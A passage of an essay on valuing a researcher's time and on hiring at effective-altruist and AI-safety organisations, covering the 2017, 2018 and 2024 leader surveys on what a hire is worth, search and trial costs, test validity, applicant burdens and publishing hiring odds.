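Some critics think it's a mistake to divide anything by hours, including a researcher's salary. She may have her best idea of the year in one afternoon, when she has the whole problem in her head, and she can't get a second one just by working another afternoon. The idea may also come from a conversation, a mentor or a holiday. This is a good argument against using one price for all her hours, but it doesn't show that they have no price. If a few of them are worth far more than the rest, it makes sense to pay a lot to keep those few free of meetings.

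Returns to extra work also tend to fall. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, studied records of British munition workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Their output was proportional to their hours up to a threshold, after which each further hour added less. The World Economic Forum (2016) puts the threshold at around 48 hours a week. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel used the same kind of records to study rest, and argued that workers who have too little time to recover from a long week do worse afterwards. Ideas are much harder to count than shells, so the 48-hour threshold isn't a direct guide for research, but researchers very likely get tired too.

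*Neutral hours*, written for the Global Priorities Project, accounts for tiredness when valuing time. A neutral hour is one that leaves a person with as much mental energy as she had at the start. If a researcher does $600 of work in an intense hour and then needs half an hour to recover, she has used an hour and a half, so her time is worth $400 per neutral hour.

In some jobs an extra hour is worth more than an average one. A reader of Ruthie's post described junior doctors who earned $25 an hour during the week, 1.5 times that for overtime and about three times that for covering shifts. The extra hours paid more partly because a doctor who already knows the patients is better than a fresh one who doesn't. The same may be true of a founder who holds a young organisation together, since two people working 60 hours have less to coordinate than three people working 40.

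Ruthie objected to comparing every good deed with an hour of paid work. The standard example is a lawyer who volunteers in a soup kitchen when she could have worked and donated her fee. Suppose she earns $100 an hour on average, but an extra hour brings in only $50, of which she would donate half. If only half of her volunteering time would otherwise have gone to work, an hour in the soup kitchen costs charity $12.50, not $100. Ruthie suggests setting a weekly budget instead, for example 50 hours for work and ten for other altruistic projects, and not putting a dollar value on the rest.

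There may be another reason to leave some hours unpriced. Pfeffer and DeVoe (2012), in *The economic evaluation of time*, argue that people whose managers constantly connect time with money learn to judge their private time the same way, and that this doesn't always make them happier. This is only a plausible worry, because part of their evidence comes from priming studies, which test whether a small cue changes behaviour and have often failed to replicate.

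### Overwork and overspending

Confusing the average hour with the marginal hour can lead to bad decisions about when to work. Suppose the researcher, whose work is worth $500 an hour on average, cancels a Sunday with friends to work for five hours, which seem to be worth $2,500. But she is tired, so each hour is worth only $100 and she gains $500. If she is then too worn out on Monday for an hour of her best work, worth $1,000, working on Sunday has left her $500 worse off. Xu's model can encourage this mistake, since it makes the work lost to holidays look more valuable. It also makes burnout look much worse, because someone who loses a year to it loses the most valuable year of her career.

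Applying the same $500 an hour to all her time can justify almost any purchase that saves some of it. A taxi home on Friday evening costs her $60 more than the bus and saves 40 minutes, which would be worth $333 if she spent them all working at her best, but she may rest instead. One effective altruist estimated that he spent nearly all the time he saved in the middle of the working day on work, but only about a third of the time he saved in the evenings and at weekends. If the same were true of her, the taxi would give her about 13 more minutes of work, worth about $22 because she would be tired.

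Lincoln Quirk, who co-founded the payments company Wave, saw people justify business-class flights on the grounds that four more hours of sleep were worth $4,000. In 2019 he wrote that a company should basically always pay to save time if saving an hour cost less than the employee's hourly wage. By 2023, in *Why Altruists Can't Have Nice Things*, he had changed his mind, mainly because he thought visible luxuries teach people that they are special. Wave had stopped paying for business-class upgrades. People who put a value on their own time also have an obvious motive to set it high, and *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) warned that this kind of spending looked wasteful and self-serving to outsiders.

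But the price put on an hour can also be too low. A reader of Quirk's essay had friends at Amazon around 2015, when the company gave highly paid developers slow laptops to show that it was frugal. The savings were tiny compared with the cost of the developers' lost time. Quirk's 2019 advice also responded to a real problem, since some of Wave's staff at the time felt unable to spend money on things that mattered.

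### Deciding with a range

Since no method gives a reliable figure, the director should use a range. He should first ask what the researcher would do with the particular hour he wants to save. Then he should write down a low and a high value, note which method produced each, and check whether he would make the same decision at both. Baxter and colleagues similarly advise government analysts to test whether different assumptions would change the conclusion, and to put the most effort into the ones that do.

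For the day of screening applications, his low estimate might be $200, which is double her wage, and his high estimate might be $400, based on the value of fixing the experiment. He can compare these estimates with the price of each hour he might buy.

| Purchase | Cost per hour gained | Worth it at $200? | Worth it at $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operations colleague screens the applications for $960 | $120 | Yes | Yes |
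| An outside recruiter does it for $3,000 | $375 | No | Yes |
| A $4,000 flight upgrade gives her four more hours of sleep | $1,000 | No | No |

If the colleague can judge the candidates, the director should hand over the applications without further analysis. He can also refuse the upgrade without it. Only the decision about the recruiter needs a better estimate, which depends on how urgent the experiment is.

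Many everyday choices don't need an estimate. *Collating widely available time/money trades* calculates that a dishwasher costs about $2 for each hour it saves and a laundry service about $7, so almost any professional who can afford them and dislikes the chores should buy both. The donation method doesn't help with purchases like these, because if an hour might be worth $50 or $85,000, the director could justify the recruiter, the upgrade and nearly anything else.

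## What organisations say a hire is worth

In surveys, leaders of effective altruist organisations have guessed at the value of an employee, much as the director guessed that an hour of his researcher's time was worth $400. Some of them named sums of $10 million or more, and the figures became well known. They contain some information, but they are a poor measure of how much good a person could do by getting such a job, which is how some readers took them.

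### Giving up a recent hire for three years

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, most of them senior staff at effective altruist organisations. It asked them how much money would make up for a typical recent hire not having been available, to them or to anyone else, for a further three years. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a median answer of $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one.

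The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents, of whom 27 priced a senior hire and 26 a junior one. This time they were asked to imagine that someone already on their staff stopped working for three years, whether for them or for anyone else. The medians rose to $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, and a third of those who priced a senior hire wanted at least $10 million. Typical senior posts were chief executive, director of research and director of operations, while junior ones included research assistant, events organiser and web developer.

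An organisation that loses an employee also saves her salary, so a careful answer would include only her value beyond that salary. On that reading, $3 million over three years, at 2,000 hours a year, is $500 an hour on top of pay.

80,000 Hours found the 2017 and 2018 answers very similar and took some confidence from that. The averages were close, but the senior median had tripled. With so few answers, a handful of new respondents could have caused this. The 2018 wording also described a worse loss, since an employer who loses a trained colleague has to start a new search, while one who never had the chance to hire that person can take another applicant. Many of the respondents may also have read the 2017 results, so similar answers in 2018 are weak confirmation.

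Sums this large can be plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed about $100 million a year to its recommended charities. If a new researcher made those recommendations 2% better, the improvement would be worth $6 million in donations over three years. Her managers' time would cost $3 million and her salary $300,000, leaving a net gain of $2.7 million. GiveWell can do this calculation because it tracks the money it directs to charities, but most AI safety nonprofits have no comparable total.

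### Three different prices in 2024

The most recent survey to ask for figures like these seems to be the one that Rethink Priorities ran with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2024. The respondents were 25 people attending the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who lead effective altruism's community-building work. Rethink asked for three prices:

- the payment that would make a leader indifferent between hiring the first and the second choice in a typical hiring round;
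- the payment that would make up for not filling the post at all;
- the sum that a major funder would have to gain for the community to be equally happy with the money or with a new member who had the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

| What leaders put a price on | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: a recent hire unavailable for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
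| 2018: a recent hire stops work for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 2018: the same (mean) | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 2024: first choice instead of second (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024: post filled instead of empty (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024: such a person joins the community (mean) | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Leaders' estimates of a senior hire's value to their organisation were at least four-fifths lower in 2024 than in 2018, probably mostly because the question changed. In 2018, they imagined going three years without a colleague they knew, whom nobody else could employ during that time, whereas in 2024 they imagined missing out on an applicant, who could work elsewhere.

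To see how much this matters, suppose a research director's work is worth $1 million a year to her employer beyond her salary. Her employer would answer the 2018 question with $3 million. If the runner-up for her job would have done it 85% as well, hiring her instead is worth only 15% of that, or $450,000. The 2024 question about an empty post didn't say how long it would stay empty, so an employer who assumed a year and a half would answer $1.5 million. All three answers describe the same person, and each is close to a figure in the table.

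In 2019, 80,000 Hours explained the gap of several hundred thousand dollars between the first and second choice by saying that managing an excellent employee takes about as much time as managing a good one. In its example, each new employee uses $100,000 of a manager's time a year. One produces $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the first adds $50,000 and the second $10,000, so the first is worth five times as much despite producing only 36% more.

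The prices for someone joining the community are much higher because they cover a whole career with any number of employers. They resemble Todd's rough 2021 estimate for 80,000 Hours that an engaged member's work was worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year, or $1 million to $10 million over 20 years. Oddly, leaders in 2024 put about the same price on a senior person's whole career as leaders in 2018 put on three years of one. Rethink notes that respondents may expect many people to drop out or may care less about work done far in the future. The leaders in 2018 and 2024 were also different people, and all their figures were guesses.

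How much the field gains from one more good applicant depends largely on what the runner-up does instead. If the runner-up finds an equally useful job, the field gains a whole researcher, and the better guide to the applicant's value is what an organisation loses when a post stays empty. If the runner-up returns to a job outside the field, the gain is only the difference between the work the two would have done in the post. The MATS interviews suggest that this is common for juniors, who outnumber the places available to them. A senior runner-up is more likely to be in demand elsewhere.

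### Past hires and future hires

The ex post value of a hire is what someone is worth to the organisation once they have been hired and have worked out. The ex ante value is what a future hire is expected to be worth, given the cost of the search and the chance of failure. The 2018 survey collected estimates of ex post value, but an employer deciding whether to recruit, or a reader deciding whether to apply, needs the ex ante value.

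Suppose a junior researcher who works out is worth $450,000 over three years, the 2018 median, and finding one takes $100,000 of senior staff time. Only half of new hires work out, and each of the others costs the organisation $50,000 more than they produce. Before the search starts, the expected value of a hire is $100,000 (half of $450,000, minus half of $50,000, minus the $100,000 search). An employer could truthfully say that a successful researcher is worth $450,000 and still decide that senior staff should spend their time on other work instead of another search. This is one reason organisations that value their last hire highly may be slow to hire again.

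Todd thought the correction was smaller. He assumed that a search takes a month of a senior person's time, worth about five months of a junior's, which would reduce the value of a junior hire over three years by 14%. His estimate leaves out hires who fail, which in the example above reduce the value by $250,000, much more than the search does. Employers can also take a long time to find out who will fail. In its 2018 hiring round, Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell which candidates suited its research jobs until they were about two months into a paid trial.

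The 80,000 Hours researcher who wrote the question asked about past hires because leaders can say how they feel about a colleague today more reliably than they can remember what they once expected of her or predict how the next search will go. The researcher later thought this framing had probably been a mistake, because a hire's value in hindsight differs from the value expected beforehand by much more than most readers realise.

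In 2019, 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers to either create an applicant who is as far ahead of the next best as the employer's last hire *seemed* to be at the time, or give a sum of money to whichever organisations or people the employer names. This wording excludes hindsight and accounts for the runner-up. The 2024 questions did much the same by asking about applicants in a typical hiring round. They still leave out most of the resources used in the search, since an employer who has a first and a second choice has already spent them.

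### What an extra donation is worth

A leader who asks for $3 million to give up a colleague may think very highly of her, but he may also have little use for another $3 million. The survey can't distinguish between the two because it measures a person's value in extra donations, which can be worth much less to an organisation than the money it already has.

The 2017 survey gives a rough idea of how much less good an extra dollar does than a dollar already in the budget. The median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28% more good, which implies that an extra dollar does on average only 28% as much. The $1 million that the median leader wanted for a senior hire would then do about as much good as $280,000 of the existing budget. This correction is somewhat too large, because the first extra dollars would do more good than the last, but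 it makes the sums look far less surprising.

An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants may be almost indifferent to another donation. In principle, its leader should consider passing the money on to a group that needs it more. 80,000 Hours doubted that many respondents thought of this, because the question was about compensating their own organisation. It also noted that leaders would have answered differently if the money had come out of their current budgets.

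This makes the figures hard to use for someone choosing between a job and earning to give. They may show that she would do more good by working for an organisation than by donating to it, but she could donate to another organisation that is short of money.

By 2024, extra money was clearly somewhat useful. The median organisation at the forum said it could take another $5 million over the next year before its spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was then. But the two questions about hiring rounds still asked how much money the leader's own organisation would need to receive, so the problem remains.

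### How respondents arrived at their answers

In 2017, many people answered one of the harder questions with the reciprocal of the number they meant. Most of the 2018 answers probably took a couple of minutes. In 2024, attendees had 30 minutes for a survey that also asked how effective altruism should divide its money between causes and how many people should visit its websites. Two later said they had felt rushed. One was especially wary of the prices for hires and would have preferred a small group to work on them at length.

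The answers to each of the 2024 questions typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Some of this variation may reflect organisations' different needs, but it means a single answer can greatly change the average. In 2017, the mean for a senior hire was $7.6 million, and leaving out one respondent cut it to $3.6 million. That person must have asked for roughly $100 million. Rethink prefers means because they show what many hires are worth in total, which matters to a funder who pays for recruitment across the whole field. The median is more useful to an employer considering one ordinary hire.

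One reader tested whether the 2024 averages were consistent with each other. He divided the value of a person joining the community by the value of getting the first choice instead of the second, and concluded that a typical senior hire would need 16 jobs, or 160 years of work at ten years a job, to have a career's worth of impact. His result for juniors was 40 jobs, but he used a figure of $50,737, which Rethink's report now gives as $88,737. With the higher figure, the result is 23 jobs, or nearly 70 years at three years a job.

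Rethink replied that the reader should have divided by the value of filling the post at all, which gives a median ratio of about five. A person could plausibly hold five jobs in a career. But this calculation assumes that each time she is hired, the runner-up finds equally useful work, which the reader thought unlikely except in a few senior roles.

It is also unclear whether respondents subtracted salaries from their valuations. The median respondent valued hiring their second choice for a junior post at $95,000 more than leaving it empty. Rethink compares this figure with the full cost of employing someone, including managers' time, and suggests that hiring the second choice may often not be worthwhile. But if respondents had already subtracted the salary, the figure means that the second choice is worth $95,000 more than their salary, and most organisations should want to hire them.

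Leaders may also overestimate what a hire is worth. A high figure makes their staff and their own work look good, and losing a particular colleague is easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it could do with the money. They may also forget that the colleague's manager would get some time back. Other errors lower the figures. A leader may worry that a high figure will discourage donors, or overlook that a junior employee could become a manager who makes it possible to hire others. 80,000 Hours thought errors had probably raised the figures overall, but it couldn't say by how much.

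### How much the figures say about AI safety

Few of the respondents worked on AI safety. Of the 37 people in the 2018 survey, five came from AI companies or groups focused mainly on AI. Others worked on animal welfare, global health or building the effective altruism community. The 2024 organisers invited people mainly for their role in decisions about effective altruism's public image and funding. Rethink and its partners also emailed about 100 other organisations, but only seven replied, and at most five said what a hire was worth.

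In the 2018 survey, 18 respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a particular AI-related job. The median was $2.5 million for technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and $1.43 million for AI strategy research, meaning research on how institutions should handle AI. The median for an AI-related job as a senior security official in the US government was also $2.5 million, but the mean was $11.83 million, so a few respondents must have given much higher figures.

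Since these people would be new to the community, the prices cover their whole careers. Respondents may have made different assumptions about what the money would otherwise have done. Some may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would cut its other grants that year, while others may have been thinking of the last dollar it would spend, which might go to global health 30 years later. Most were also valuing jobs at organisations they didn't work for.

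All these figures also predate the AI tools that employers described to MATS in late 2025. Those tools may have widened the gap in value between junior and senior hires.

### Using the figures

The ratio between the values given for senior and junior hires is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because a leader who places little value on extra donations will inflate both amounts alike. The 2024 medians for senior hires were four to five times those for junior hires on all three questions. The ratio was four in 2017 and nearly seven in 2018. Rethink thinks the gap in pay at many of these organisations is probably smaller. If so, an organisation with money for one more salary should usually prefer a senior person, provided it can find one. But the ratio partly reflects the jobs that leaders had in mind. In 2018 they were sometimes comparing a founder with an events organiser, which is a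 poor guide to the difference in value between a researcher with eight years' experience and one with two.

The dollar amounts are most useful to someone who already works at one of these organisations and is thinking of leaving to earn money to donate to it. If her employer would want $450,000 in exchange for losing her for three years, she would have to donate about $150,000 a year to make up for leaving. Someone with a job offer can make a similar comparison but should use a lower figure, because the employer still has to train her and she may not suit the job.

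An application is worth far less than a hire because most applications fail. 80,000 Hours put the chance of success for any one application at under 10%, and sometimes well under. If an applicant has a 5% chance of being the first choice for a junior post, and the first choice is worth $88,737 more than the second, her application is worth about $4,400 to the employer, before subtracting her time and the time it takes to assess her. That may well justify a day's work, but not much more. If she gets an offer, she can ask the employer how far ahead of the next candidate she was, and the answer will be more informative than an average from 25 people at other organisations.

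## Deciding whether to hire, and whom

The median leader in the 2018 survey wanted $3 million to give up a senior colleague for three years, yet the same organisations hired slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey, estimated that they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year. If a hire was worth so much, it was fair to ask why they didn't hire hundreds of people.

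### Reasons to hire slowly

80,000 Hours answered that small teams have trouble absorbing people quickly. The organisations it surveyed all had fewer than about 30 staff. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of colleagues who might misunderstand each other, and a team of 20 contains 190. If a team of 20 decides it can take in four newcomers a year, it will care a great deal who they are, and will reject the fifth-best applicant even if that person is very good.

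A bad hire can also do more harm than leaving the role unfilled. 80,000 Hours thought that one disgruntled employee could temporarily undo the work of several good ones, and that even in well-run projects a substantial fraction of hires leave before they have contributed more than it took to find and manage them. Managers won't give new hires high-stakes work until they have trained and watched them for some time. The search takes senior staff away from work only they can do, such as making grants or meeting government officials.

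These are good reasons for an employer to be careful, but a reader who had recruited for an organisation outside effective altruism pointed out that each one also lowers the value of taking a job with that employer. Suppose a new employee would produce $1 million of value, but her managers could produce $950,000 by using the time they would spend on her for something else. She adds only $50,000. If she could have donated $200,000 from a better-paid job over the same period, she should have kept that job.

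80,000 Hours replied that expensive hiring also makes donations less valuable if they go towards new hires. The reader instead expected an organisation that can't hire any faster to spend extra money on something else, such as higher salaries, advertising or grants to other groups. The reader's argument seems stronger, since 80,000 Hours had explained slow hiring mostly by obstacles that money doesn't remove.

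### Adding up a hire

A director can combine these considerations in a sum:

Expected gain = (value of the hire if it works × chance that it works) − (senior hours × value of an hour)

Suppose a nonprofit wants to hire a junior researcher. The numbers here are illustrative. A successful hire would be worth $272,222, the average value that leaders put on filling a junior post in 2024, assuming they had already subtracted the salary. The search takes 160 hours of senior time, or about a month, and has a 70% chance of producing a successful hire. Its expected value is therefore 70% of $272,222, or about $190,600, which is about $1,190 per hour of senior time. The search is worth starting if an hour of senior time is worth less than that.

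The new researcher also needs supervision. Four hours a week for 48 weeks adds 192 hours, which brings the total to 352 and lowers the break-even value to about $541.

| Chance that the hire works | Break-even value of a senior hour, search only | Search and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $851 | $387 |
| 70% | $1,191 | $541 |
| 90% | $1,531 | $696 |

At a 70% chance, a director whose senior staff's time is worth $400 an hour should go ahead whether or not he counts the supervision. If their time is worth $600 an hour, he should go ahead only if he can ignore the supervision, and people disagree about whether he can. Todd thought that leaders had already subtracted it when they estimated what losing a hire would cost. In his example, a new hire could raise $1 million, but she would earn $100,000 and take up management time that could have raised $800,000. Her employer should then say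 that losing her would cost $100,000, not $1 million. If Todd is right, subtracting the 192 hours of supervision would count them twice.

The reader who had argued with 80,000 Hours doubted that leaders were so careful, because in conversation they tended to lower their figures or add caveats when pressed about the staff time a hire would take. Directors can avoid this problem by estimating a new person's output themselves and then subtracting the hours of supervision.

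A reasonable guess is that a search takes 160 hours. In *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, abrahamrowe (2025), a recruiter who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds, typically spends 50 to 60 hours on hiring someone to manage directly and expects other people to spend about the same total. *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* reports that the Effective Altruism Foundation spent about 400 hours filling two posts, including time spent designing the process, and expected to need about 250 the next time. Not all of these hours came from senior staff.

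The director needs a higher chance of success to start a search than to hire a candidate he has already found. At $400 an hour, the search and supervision together cost $140,800, so he should start only if he expects at least a 52% chance that the hire will work out. Once he has a candidate, he has already spent the 160 hours of searching, and only the $76,800 of supervision remains. Hiring her is then better than leaving the post empty if her chance of working out is above 28%. If a failed hire would do another $50,000 of damage, the thresholds rise to 59% and 39%.

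The usual advice is much stricter. The Effective Altruism Foundation's rule was not to hire at all without a great candidate. This makes sense if the team has few places and might fill this one with someone better next year, or if a failed hire could do lasting damage. Otherwise, a director who rejects every finalist because none is outstanding may be wasting a month of senior staff time.

### What the tests can predict

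According to abrahamrowe, even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. That is good enough to rule out weak applicants but not to choose between strong ones. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and that both follow a bell curve. One finalist scores two standard deviations above the average applicant, which puts her in roughly the top 2%, and another scores one and a half above. The higher scorer will do the job better only about 58% of the time. She will do better than an applicant who scored one standard deviation below average 89% of the time.

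Researchers don't agree on which hiring methods best predict job performance. A well-known 1998 review ranked work samples first. Its 2016 update ranked them far lower and favoured tests of general mental ability. In 2021, other researchers argued that dubious statistical choices had made the ability tests look much better than they were. Employers can rarely settle the question from their own records, because an employer who rejects everyone with a low score never finds out how those people would have done.

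The Effective Altruism Foundation published unusually detailed records of its hiring round for an operations analyst and a research analyst, which drew 66 applications. Applicants first sent a CV, answered 13 essay questions and took a 40-minute reasoning test of visual puzzles. Those who passed did a work test, which took about two hours for the operations job and four for the research job. The next stages were two 45-minute interviews and then a trial week in the office, during which the foundation called referees.

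The foundation learned a lot from the work tests, the trial week and the referees, but little from the interviews, perhaps because the essay questions had already covered the same topics. Scores in the first stage, which combined essays, CV and puzzles, had a correlation of 0.57 with work test scores for the operations job and −0.06 for the research job. Only seven operations candidates and nine research candidates took the work tests, so either correlation could be due to chance. The foundation also couldn't check any of its scores against performance in the job.

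*Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* describes another hiring round in which the interview screened out few applicants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, had 85 applicants for a software job. It interviewed 48 of them and passed 45. Some then withdrew, and of the 35 who did the trial task, only eight passed. If CEA had set the task before the interview, it could have avoided most of those interviews, although applicants would have had to spend more time. Years of experience, level of degree and spelling mistakes were poor predictors of who would get through the process.

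Reference calls may be the quickest way to get good information about a candidate, since one call can draw on years of working together. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's hiring round, none of the calls decided the outcome, but they gave the foundation a clearer picture of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Asking for references uses up favours, though, and one commenter had avoided applying for certain jobs because the employer wanted references at the start. It makes sense to call just before a trial, when few candidates remain and the employer is about to spend a week or more on each.

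### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

Open Philanthropy's search for generalist research analysts, which began in February 2018 and took a full year, was the most ambitious attempt to find out who could do the work. Applicants went through a CV screen, three paid at-home work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month trial in its office, and 12 took part. It paid them a salary, helped them move, and promised three months' severance to anyone who didn't get an offer.

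The organisation hired four of the 12 people who did trials, plus one person who had done so well on the work tests that a trial seemed unnecessary. The trials took 36 months of candidates' time in total, or nine months for each person hired through them, not counting the time of the staff who ran them. But the organisation usually needed about two months of a trial to judge a candidate, and Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, doubted that it could reduce this to much less than four to six weeks.

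Much of the work was new, which was part of the difficulty. Open Philanthropy wanted analysts to judge how well its past grants had turned out, for example, but it had hardly done this before and had no finished examples to show them. Designing tests was also hard. The tests it borrowed from GiveWell were fair and reliable because GiveWell had refined them for years, but they were less relevant to the job. Its own test, which imitated the evaluation of a grant, may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Participants also found the trial more stressful than the organisers had expected.

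Muehlhauser concluded that his organisation, Open Philanthropy, had a strong pool of applicants but was weak at assessing and using them. He suspected that several of the people it turned down could have excelled there later. Open Philanthropy decided to write training materials, evaluate its tests and run fewer trials at a time, tailoring each to the person.

Personal encouragement also mattered in this round. Of the 58 people who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. Three of the five people hired might well not have applied if someone at Open Philanthropy hadn't urged them to. An employer that only posts an advertisement may therefore miss some of its best candidates. Relying on networks has a drawback too, because they mostly turn up people who resemble the existing staff,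 and Muehlhauser counted the lack of diversity among applicants as a failure.

### Trials, and applications written with AI

Many employers still trust trials most, according to the 2025 MATS interviews, but whether a trial is worth its cost depends on the post. Take the two finalists whose test scores gave a 58% chance of picking the better one, and suppose a trial week would raise this to 75%. If the better finalist for a junior post is worth $88,737 more than the other, the average gap leaders gave in 2024, the trial is worth 17% of that, or about $15,000. It might cost $13,000 (25 senior hours at $400 each, plus $3,000 in pay for the two candidates), which makes it barely worthwhile. For a senior post, where the average gap was $455,278, the same improvement is worth about $77,000, which would justify a much longer trial.

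Senior candidates are the least able to do a work trial. The Effective Altruism Foundation considered offering a choice between one week and four. A commenter objected that hardly anyone with a job could take four weeks off for what had been a 50% chance of an offer, and that people who could manage only one week would have less time to prove themselves. Even short tests can put people off. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, an applicant with 15 years' experience said they lost enthusiasm for an exciting job when they saw that it required a seven-hour work test, even though the test was paid. Employers could instead pay such candidates to do a small piece of real work over several weekends, or rely more on references.

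The early stages have become harder to run because there are so many more applications. The number of applications per hire is four times its 2021 level, according to figures from the recruiting software company Ashby, reported by TechIntelPro in 2026. AI tools make applications easier to write, and a take-home test now partly measures how well a candidate uses them. Employers may want this, since the job will probably involve the same tools, but an employer who needs to know how a candidate thinks unaided has to watch her work or talk to her about the test afterwards.

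AI could also help to read applications, but in late 2025 abrahamrowe found that organisations had struggled to automate large parts of their review or didn't trust the results. Review is hard to automate well because employers have no record of which rejected applicants would have succeeded, so a system that imitates their past decisions will also repeat their mistakes.

A director can at least check whether such a system's choices match his staff's. Suppose he has 670 applications, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. He could give a colleague 50 that the system rejected and 50 that it passed, without telling her which are which. Reading these would take her a little over eight hours. If she would have interviewed several of the rejected applicants, he shouldn't rely on the system, though matching choices wouldn't show that the choices were right.

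### What applicants spend

Applicants spend most of the hours that go into hiring, so an employer's own calculation leaves those hours out. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes one person's applications for 20 positions at effective altruist organisations, none of which led to an offer. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the writer guessed that looking for jobs and sorting out visas took the same amount of time again. The longest application took 50 hours and ended after a second work test. The writer was paid for some of this time in only four of the 20 applications.

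This was a strong applicant who often reached the later stages, where the long tests are. Most people drop out sooner. CEA estimated that applicants who got past its first screen spent an average of 1.9 hours on the later stages. But the total across all applicants can still be large. If 300 people each spend two hours on an application, 30 do a three-hour test and five do a 20-hour trial, they spend 790 hours in total. The person hired spends 25 of those hours. At $40 an hour, the other 765 hours cost about $30,600, a sixth of the expected value of the junior hire in the earlier example.

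Rejected applicants still benefit from some of the time they spend applying. One applicant said that most rejections had been useful, especially where the test involved writing a research proposal. But the people who learn most this way tend to be those who get furthest, and they also have the most valuable alternative uses for their time.

Applicants lose more when they put their careers on hold. Some leave stable jobs before they have an offer, or use up their savings while they search. *Thank You For Your Time* (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for work in effective altruism. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 75 mentioned feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Many people feel that way about looking for any job, and the survey mostly reached people who hadn't found one. But the 19 people who gave interviews also had specific complaints. Most said employers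 explained the stages of the process clearly but not how they made decisions, and many had received no useful explanation after long tests. Some had seen an employer advertise the same post again after hundreds of people applied, and wondered whether the job was real.

Vague appeals for "talent" make this worse. Nick (2026) raised the question again in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why well-qualified people still couldn't find jobs on supposedly neglected problems. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board gave the familiar reasons that many applicants lacked context or particular skills and that employers lacked the capacity to manage more people. Another commenter compared this to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city, runs out after 50 customers and tells the rest that the tacos really are delicious. Applicants who respond to such appeals and are turned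 away may not try again.

### Publishing the bar and the odds

The restaurant could have advertised tacos for the first 50 customers. An employer can do something similar by saying how many people applied last time, how many reached each stage, and what the successful ones could do that the others couldn't. CEA's *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022) gives the numbers for a product manager it hired in 2021:

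| Stage | Candidates | Chance of getting the job from here |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 52 | 2% |
| Screening interview | 28 | 4% |
| Trial task | 20 | 5% |
| Later interview | 7 | 14% |
| Work trial | 2 | 50% |

From these figures, an applicant can see that a quick application is unlikely to succeed but takes little of her time, and that she shouldn't resign from her job before or even during the work trial. She can also decide how many employers to approach. If each application has a 2% chance of leading to an offer and the results are independent, 20 applications would give her only about a one-in-three chance of at least one offer.

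Such figures can also mislead. CEA first reported that it hired 2.4% of applicants for its main posts. A reader noticed that this left out a post for which CEA had hired nobody, and calculated that including it lowered the rate to 1.85%. CEA agreed that this figure was more useful. The reader also disputed CEA's claim that an applicant's chance of an offer was similar to the industry average. CEA had made an offer to one in 52 applicants for the product manager job, while the technology companies it used for comparison made offers to about one in 12. CEA removed the claim, though it still thought the two groups of applicants were too different to support a firm conclusion. Employers should therefore publish the raw counts and include searches that failed.

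The main argument against publishing the odds is that they may scare off good candidates, since confidence is a poor guide to ability. Two of the four people who reached the Effective Altruism Foundation's trial week had applied only after the foundation persuaded them to, and Todd knew of several people who got jobs they had almost not applied for because they thought the competition was too strong. But an employer can publish low odds and still write to promising people individually, and a clear description of the hiring standard may encourage modest applicants who meet it. One commenter on the 2018 puzzle suggested that more people should *consider* each job and fewer should apply.

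Some job seekers would rather employers capped the number of applications, for example at 70 or 100. One argued that the best of a tenth of the applicants would hardly be worse than the best of them all. Suppose again that ability follows a bell curve and that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. The top scorer among 500 applicants would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better at the job than a typical applicant, and the top scorer among 50 about 1.1. That is a noticeable loss for a job where small differences in ability matter a lot. But doubling the pool from 50 to 100 adds only 0.13 standard deviations, so an employer with 100 serious applicants has little reason to advertise for more. A cap also favours people who check job boards daily over busy people who already have jobs.

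Employers would do better to ask applicants for less at the start. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) recommends short first applications, with longer tasks only for those who advance. The Effective Altruism Foundation concluded that its 13 essay questions were too many and planned to cut them to between three and five.

Employers can also do more for people they nearly hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) suggests telling applicants when they met the bar but missed out only for lack of room, and letting them skip the first round at similar programmes. Otherwise someone who came sixth for five places gets the same email as someone who came last, and may draw the same conclusion about their ability. *Applying to EA orgs?* (2025), by a recruiter at a nonprofit that helps people start charities, reports that many people who went on to found a charity had been rejected in an earlier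 round.

### Signs of hiring too slowly or too fast

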